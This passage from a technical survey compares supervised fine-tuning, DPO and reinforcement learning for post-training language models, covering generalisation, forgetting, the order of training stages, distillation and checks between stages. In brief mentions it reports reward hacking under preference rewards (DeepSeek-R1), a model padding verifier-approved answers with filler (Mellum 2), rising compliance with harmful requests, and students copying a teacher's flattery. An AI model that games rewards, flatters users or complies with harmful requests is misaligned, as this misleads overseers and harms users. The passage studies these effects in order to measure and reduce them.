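The scores are success rates in per cent, except in the rows for type of direction, which give the accuracy of individual steps. Reinforcement learning raised all six scores and SFT lowered all six. However, the gains on the new card rule were only three or four points, and they depended on letting the model revise its answer after the verifier's feedback. The score on the new rule rose by 6.0 points with ten attempts but by only 0.5 with one.

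Chu and colleagues also found limits to reinforcement learning. Every run on the text card game failed without prior SFT, because the base model wrote long, unstructured answers and the program could not extract a result from them. Reinforcement learning also could not fix a checkpoint that SFT had overtrained on one rule.

The drop from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent in navigation may be due more to the training prompts than to SFT. If every prompt asks for compass directions, the model can learn to give them without using the instruction. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces most of the apparent memorisation to such fixed prompts. In its experiments on decision-making tasks, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning when the training data had varied instructions and worked reasoning. For models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on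 the data, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap.

### Matching the amount of data

Most comparisons train SFT on one solution per question but reinforcement learning on several. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected this imbalance in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve other tasks, including science and planning. GRPO, with eight responses per question, raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct response per question scored lower, whether the response came from the larger Qwen3-14B or from the model that GRPO had trained.

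The researchers then increased the SFT data. With as many correct responses as GRPO had used, about 39,000, SFT came close to GRPO on the other tasks. When they added about 98,000 incorrect responses, to equal the total that GRPO had generated, SFT matched GRPO. Incorrect responses can help because many of them contain useful steps before the error. SFT on a mixture of responses, 90 per cent from the GRPO-trained model and 10 per cent from Qwen3-14B, beat GRPO.

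Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to variety. They had a language model label the method used in each response and found 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger datasets included more of the rare ones, and the trained models used those methods more often on the other tasks.

This is good evidence that what a model learns depends more on the responses than on the loss. It doesn't show that developers can skip reinforcement learning, because the winning mixture came mostly from a model already trained that way. The test scores also need careful interpretation. On MMLU-Pro, where each question has up to ten options, the untrained model scored 9.2 per cent, the GRPO model 45.7 and the model trained on Qwen3-14B's responses 1.1. Guessing would score far higher than 1.1 per cent, so that model was probably failing to give its answers in the expected form. Some of the apparent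 improvement in reasoning after GRPO may be better formatting.

### Forgetting

Training on a new task can also damage a model's existing abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and using software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They ran dozens of versions of SFT and of GRPO without a KL penalty, then compared models that reached the same score on the new task. GRPO left the old abilities nearly unchanged, while SFT reduced them, most of all when the new task was maths.

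The amount of forgetting depended mainly on how far the policy had moved on the new task's prompts, measured by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. This distance explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting for the language models. In a small image-recognition experiment it explained 96 per cent, far more than changes in the network's weights did. A developer can track this distance without deciding which old abilities to test.

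Shenfeld and colleagues then tested which part of reinforcement learning keeps the distance small, and found that it was training on the policy's own responses rather than the negative weight on wrong ones. On the chemistry questions, GRPO caused about as little forgetting as a version that trains only on the policy's own correct responses. SimPO, which lowers the probability of wrong responses but learns from stored data, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. In the image experiment, where the researchers could calculate the labels that needed the smallest change, SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

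Staying close to the reference policy is an advantage only if the developer doesn't need what a larger move would teach. In the running example, the always-correct policy closest to the reference gives A 40 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent, with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ = log 2, or 0.69. SFT on a demonstrator who always gives A produces a policy with a KL of log 5, or 1.61. But the SFT policy has a utility of 2, against 1.40 for the closer policy, because the demonstrations also teach the model to explain its answers.

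Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient training reaches the closest optimal policy, but only in an idealised version where each round finds an exact projection. Ordinary small steps without a KL penalty can lead to a different policy. In the example, the policy drifts towards giving only B, at a distance of log(1/0.3), or 1.20. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same collapse onto whichever valid strategy was most common at the start.

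Cheng and colleagues also show that reinforcement learning does not reliably prevent forgetting. They used it to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse. On 240 questions, the average number of different strategies in the Qwen model's responses fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Performance on another task can fall if it needs a strategy that became rare.

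SFT on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B did more damage, especially to Gemma, which got worse on every type of task outside maths. The demonstrations probably suited the Qwen model better because they came from a related model. The Qwen model trained with SFT still scored higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, than both Qwen models trained with reinforcement learning.

Smaller studies mostly agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a negligible loss on IFEval after reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that SFT learned a science task faster but disrupted more of the internal circuits behind older abilities, and that KL divergence did not fully predict the damage. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cites work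 in which SFT caused less forgetting when its examples were close to the model's own responses.

A developer can apply that last result with little compute by running SFT on the model's own filtered samples. If only outside demonstrations are available, the developer can give less weight to tokens to which the starting model assigns low probability. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) takes these weights from a frozen copy of the starting model, which avoids the feedback loop in DFT. On three medical tests, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 35.8 per cent accuracy with this method and 33.4 per cent with plain SFT.

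### A decision table

The methods also differ in how much compute they need, mainly because reinforcement learning has to keep generating responses. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that SFT depends heavily on the quality of its demonstrations, and that reinforcement learning without demonstrations often needs extensive exploration. Zhao and colleagues add that outside examples can introduce behaviour the model would not reliably produce, while training on its own responses corrects its behaviour in the situations it gets into.

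The table applies these findings to the choice of method. Most of the evidence comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so for much larger models the table is best used as a list of things to try first.

| What the developer has | Cost | Responses from the current policy | Method favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good demonstrations and no way to score new responses | Low: one model and no generation | None | SFT, with varied prompts and several solutions to each |
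| Stored comparisons and little computing power | Low: the policy, plus reference probabilities computed once | None | Offline DPO, on pairs close to the model's own responses |
| Comparisons and enough computing power to generate responses | Medium to high: a reward model, plus regular generation | A new batch every 5 to 10 updates, or every update | A reward model, then semi-online DPO, PPO or GRPO |
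| A reliable verifier and tasks that the model sometimes solves | High: several responses to each question | Every update for GRPO, every 10 to 100 for DPO | RLVR |
| A reliable verifier and tasks that the model almost never solves | High: demonstrations as well as generation | Few at first, since nearly all would fail | SFT on some demonstrations, then RLVR |
| A reliable verifier, a small budget and old abilities to protect | Medium: generation in occasional batches | One batch per round | SFT on the model's own passing responses |
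| Some tasks with a verifier and others with only a reward model | High: both kinds of scoring, plus generation | Every update in the runs tested | One run that mixes both rewards |

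## Ordering the methods in one training run

Developers of general-purpose models often have demonstrations, comparisons and verifiers, and they use them one after another. The most common order is SFT, then preference training, then reinforcement learning with a verifier. Each stage starts from the model the previous one produced.

### What each stage prepares for the next

SFT comes first because reinforcement learning can reward only the responses that the policy produces. If a correct response has a probability of 0.1 per cent, only about 0.8 per cent of eight-sample groups contain one, so GRPO learns from about one group in 125. If SFT on demonstrations raises the probability to 10 per cent, about 57 per cent of groups contain a correct response.

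Comparisons can then teach qualities that no program checks, such as a clear explanation, and a verifier can remove the remaining wrong answers. In the running example, accurate comparisons at $\beta = 1$ give an expected utility of 1.35. A verifier alone gives at most 1.40 if it keeps the reference policy's 2 to 3 ratio of A (correct and explained) to B (correct without working). Preference training changes that ratio to about 9 to 5. If verifier training then removes the wrong answers and keeps the new ratio, the policy gives A 64 per cent of the time and B 36 per cent, for an expected utility of 1.64.

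In theory, preference training and verifier training could come in either order. If each stage has a KL penalty that measures distance from its own starting policy, it multiplies every probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. After two stages the exact solution is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r_1(y)/\beta_1 + r_2(y)/\beta_2\big),$$

and the sum is the same whichever reward comes first. The order matters in practice because training stops before the optimum, the policy can learn only from responses it samples, and many developers drop the penalty. SFT does not fit this formula. Trained to convergence, it copies the demonstrations whatever policy it started from, so a final SFT stage would erase the earlier ones unless their results were already in its data.

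### Demonstrations, comparisons, then a verifier

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name RLVR in *Tülu 3*, which describes how they post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models at the Allen Institute for AI. They began with SFT on about 939,000 prompts, then ran DPO on about 354,000 synthetic comparisons, many of which included the SFT model's own responses. They chose DPO largely to save computing time. In a trial, PPO with a reward model scored slightly lower and took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. The last stage, RLVR, used 30,000 prompts, half of them maths problems and half instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. A response earned 10 points if it passed and nothing if it failed.

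*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same institute kept this order a year later for a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think. The demonstrations contained long reasoning, and the comparisons paired responses of clearly different quality. Reinforcement learning covered maths, code and following exact instructions, along with some general chat that no program can check. The first run lasted 750 steps. The team later continued it to 2,300, which took another 21 days on 224 GPUs.

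| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, average of 12 tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | – |
| Tülu 3 8B, school maths (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | – |
| Tülu 3 8B, chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | – |
| Tülu 3 8B, safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | – |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
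| Olmo 3 Think 32B, chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

In Tülu 3, the verifier mostly improved the skills it checked. The 8B model's average rose by only 0.4 points in the last stage, and the 70B model's average did not change. Olmo 3 gained much more from reinforcement learning, particularly in the longer training run. Ettinger and colleagues say its performance had not levelled off when they ran out of computing time.

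*WildTrace* (2026), a project on detecting training data, gives settings for repeating this sequence with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The learning rate was $8\times10^{-5}$ for SFT and $1\times10^{-6}$ for both DPO and GRPO, with eight responses per question. The $\beta$ for DPO was 5, far above the usual 0.1. Lambert and colleagues also used 5, but their version of DPO averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of adding them up. For a 200-token response, that is equivalent to a $\beta$ of 0.025 in the ordinary loss.

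### Sequences that alternate or leave out comparisons

DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT and reinforcement learning twice. Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned the same pretrained model they had used for R1-Zero on thousands of readable examples of long reasoning, to avoid R1-Zero's poor writing. They then ran reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, including one for staying in a single language.

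Next, they used the resulting model to generate new demonstrations and kept the good ones. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which they added 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks. They then fine-tuned the pretrained model on all 800,000, which carried over the gains from reinforcement learning through the SFT data. In the final stage, rules scored the reasoning tasks, and reward models scored helpfulness and safety. They used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

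| DeepSeek-R1 after | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SFT | 71.7 | 50.1 | 59.0 |
| First reinforcement learning | 72.0 | 55.8 | 74.0 |
| Second SFT | 78.1 | 62.1 | 78.1 |
| Second reinforcement learning | 83.3 | 87.6 | 79.8 |

The small first set of demonstrations made the model much better than R1-Zero at following instructions, but 19 points worse on AIME. The first verifier stage recovered most of those points. The final stage, the only one with preference rewards, produced almost all of the late gain in chat.

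Some recent developers skip comparisons. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, built Mellum 2 with SFT followed by RLVR. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) say that a program can unambiguously check the answer to every training prompt, so they did not need a reward model, whose noise could dominate the gradient. This is slightly overstated, because their graders include a language model that judges free-form answers. The model has 12 billion parameters and uses 2.5 billion of them for each token. JetBrains trained an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Thinking version, which reasons first. Reinforcement learning for each version used about 260,000 prompts covering code, maths, tool use, instruction following, puzzles and general knowledge.

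Reinforcement learning raised the Instruct model's average on AIME 2025 and 2026 from 29.9 to 41.7, and its score on a multi-turn tool-calling test from 43.1 to 66.3. The Thinking model's AIME average rose from 20.0 to 58.4, but it had scored lower than the Instruct model after SFT, so part of its larger gain may have come from correcting this initial weakness.

*CUA-Master* follows the same order, SFT and then reinforcement learning, to train a model to operate computers. After three rounds of SFT, the last on about 115,000 tasks, progress on the easier tests had begun to level off. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on about 12,000 tasks, with eight attempts at each and a verifier to check the outcome. This raised scores on the two harder benchmarks by about 15 points each, to 36.9 and 25.0.

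### Which gains belong to a stage

Nearly all of these figures compare a model before and after a stage. They show that the stage helped at that point in the sequence. But the stage also added new prompts and more computation, so another round of SFT on the same prompts might have produced part of the gain.

Two experiments come closer to isolating the effect of a single stage, DPO. Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR on school maths from an SFT checkpoint and from a DPO checkpoint trained from it. Both runs reached the same reward on the training questions, but at the same $\beta$ the run that skipped DPO moved further from its starting policy. Starting from the stronger DPO checkpoint usually gave better scores on new questions. Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved Olmo 3 more after DPO than directly after SFT. Neither result shows that the stage before reinforcement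 learning has to use comparisons.

Comparing R1-Zero with R1 is a weaker test of removing SFT, because R1 also had far more data and a second round of reinforcement learning. Their similar AIME scores suggest that a strong enough base model doesn't need demonstrations for maths. A weaker base model may need them, as Chu and colleagues found with their text card game.

Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the verifier's score for the same maths answers. The verifier alone gave better maths results and less erratic averages. The mixed runs of Lanchantin and colleagues kept the two kinds of reward separate, using each on different prompts.

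### A teacher's probabilities as the reward

On-policy distillation takes its reward from a stronger model, the teacher. The model being trained, called the student, writes a response, and the teacher reads it and computes the probability it would have given to each token. The reward for a token is

$$\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher would have given it 0.06, the reward is −2.30. If the teacher would have given it 0.9, the reward is +0.41.

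Added up over a response and averaged over the student's samples, these rewards equal $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)$. The method is therefore a case of the standard objective. Take as the reward the teacher's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the reference policy cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T).$$

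In on-policy distillation, the best policy is the teacher's. SFT on the teacher's responses has the same optimum, but on-policy distillation also trains the student in situations it reaches through its own mistakes.

A teacher scores every token of a 1,000-token response, whereas a verifier gives the whole response one score. The teacher's scores also remain informative when all eight attempts at a question fail. Distillation therefore needs less computation than reinforcement learning, provided a good teacher already exists. Verma cites a report by the developers of the Qwen models that distillation reached a leading maths score with about a tenth of the computation. He turned to distillation after reinforcement learning had failed to teach a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in whole software projects, and he advises testing the teacher on the task first. The student is also trained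 to copy the teacher's faults. If the teacher flatters users in 5 per cent of its responses, a student that has learned perfectly will do the same.

### How one stage undoes another

SFT can remove the variety in responses that reinforcement learning needs. Suppose a model's average accuracy is 30 per cent. If it has a 30 per cent chance of solving each question, 94 per cent of groups of eight responses to the same question will contain both correct and wrong ones. If too many passes over the demonstrations have made it always right on some questions and always wrong on the rest, its average accuracy can still be 30 per cent. But all the responses in each group then get the same reward, so GRPO gets no learning signal from them.

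Preference training can make a model worse at tasks with exact answers. DPO lowered Olmo 3's IFEval score by 3.3 points at 32 billion parameters and by 2.0 at 7 billion. It also lowered the largest Tülu 3 model's score on competition maths from 63.4 to 59.9. In all three cases, the verifier stage then raised the score above its level before DPO.

Verifier training can in turn undo what the model learned from comparisons. DPO raised the larger Olmo 3 model's AlpacaEval score by 9.5 points, and reinforcement learning then erased the whole gain, even though its prompts included general chat. The smaller model's score kept rising during reinforcement learning, from 50.6 to 52.1, so the loss is not inevitable. The developer may also accept the loss for gains elsewhere, since the longer run raised the larger model's score on IFBench, a harder test of following exact instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1.

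Kojic and colleagues saw the style of Mellum 2 change in an early run, when the Instruct model began to reason aloud in answers that were meant to be brief, repeating phrases such as "wait" and "let me think". The verifier still marked these answers correct. The team then reduced the reward for correct answers that contained many such phrases. Near the end of training, maths responses averaged 0.6 of them, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The reported frequencies imply that responses also became about a third as long, so the model had not just replaced these phrases with other filler.

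Safety can also fall without any change in the training reward. Mellum 2's Instruct model complied with 8.4 per cent of harmful requests on the HarmBench test after SFT and 23.1 per cent after reinforcement learning. This may be because the SFT data included refusals, while none of the six areas in the reinforcement learning data was about safety. Kojic and colleagues instead blame a known tendency of preference optimisation to weaken refusals, but Mellum 2 had no preference stage. In Tülu 3 8B, most of the fall in safety came during DPO, whereas Olmo 3 became safer with longer reinforcement learning. Developers therefore need to measure the effect in each run.

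The most direct protection is to keep some prompts from every earlier stage in the later ones, with a reward suited to each. A KL penalty can also help, but Mellum 2 was trained without one.

### Tests between stages

A developer should test each new checkpoint on what the earlier stages taught as well as on what the latest stage was meant to improve.

| Before starting | Test of the current model | Reason to wait |
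|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Sixteen responses to each of a few hundred prompts | The responses are nearly identical, so comparisons would contain little information |
| Verifier training | Pass rate for each question, and whether the checker can read the answers | Few questions have both passes and failures |
| Verifier training | Maths, code and exact instructions, compared with the SFT model | Scores have fallen by more than the verifier is likely to recover |
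| Release | Blind comparisons with the preference-trained model on open-ended requests | People prefer the earlier model |
| Release | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that sound harmful | The model complies with the first kind or refuses the second more often than before |

Comparing each new checkpoint with every earlier one is important. Olmo 3's chat score fell by 4.4 points in the first stretch of reinforcement learning and 5.1 in the second, so a developer who looked only at the second drop would see about half of the total loss.

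Small changes in score may be noise. Ettinger and colleagues repeated their evaluations three times on 14 models and found a typical standard deviation of 1.2 points for AlpacaEval, 0.9 for IFEval and 0.25 for the MATH benchmark. The standard deviation of the difference between two single evaluations is $\sqrt2$ times as large, so a change of less than about 3.5 points on AlpacaEval, or 0.7 on MATH, could easily be chance. Both of Olmo 3's falls on AlpacaEval are larger. These figures don't include the variation between training runs, which a developer can measure only by repeating a stage.

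Testing this thoroughly takes a lot of computing. Evaluation used 10 to 20 per cent of the Olmo 3 team's computing budget while they developed their recipe on the smaller model. The scores used to choose a checkpoint also need an independent check. Lambert and colleagues examined a checkpoint every 40 to 100 steps of RLVR and kept the one that did best on their development tests. They had set aside a second group of tests covering most of the same skills, and did not look at those scores during development. The second group contained no safety test, so they had no independent check on safety, the skill that had declined most.
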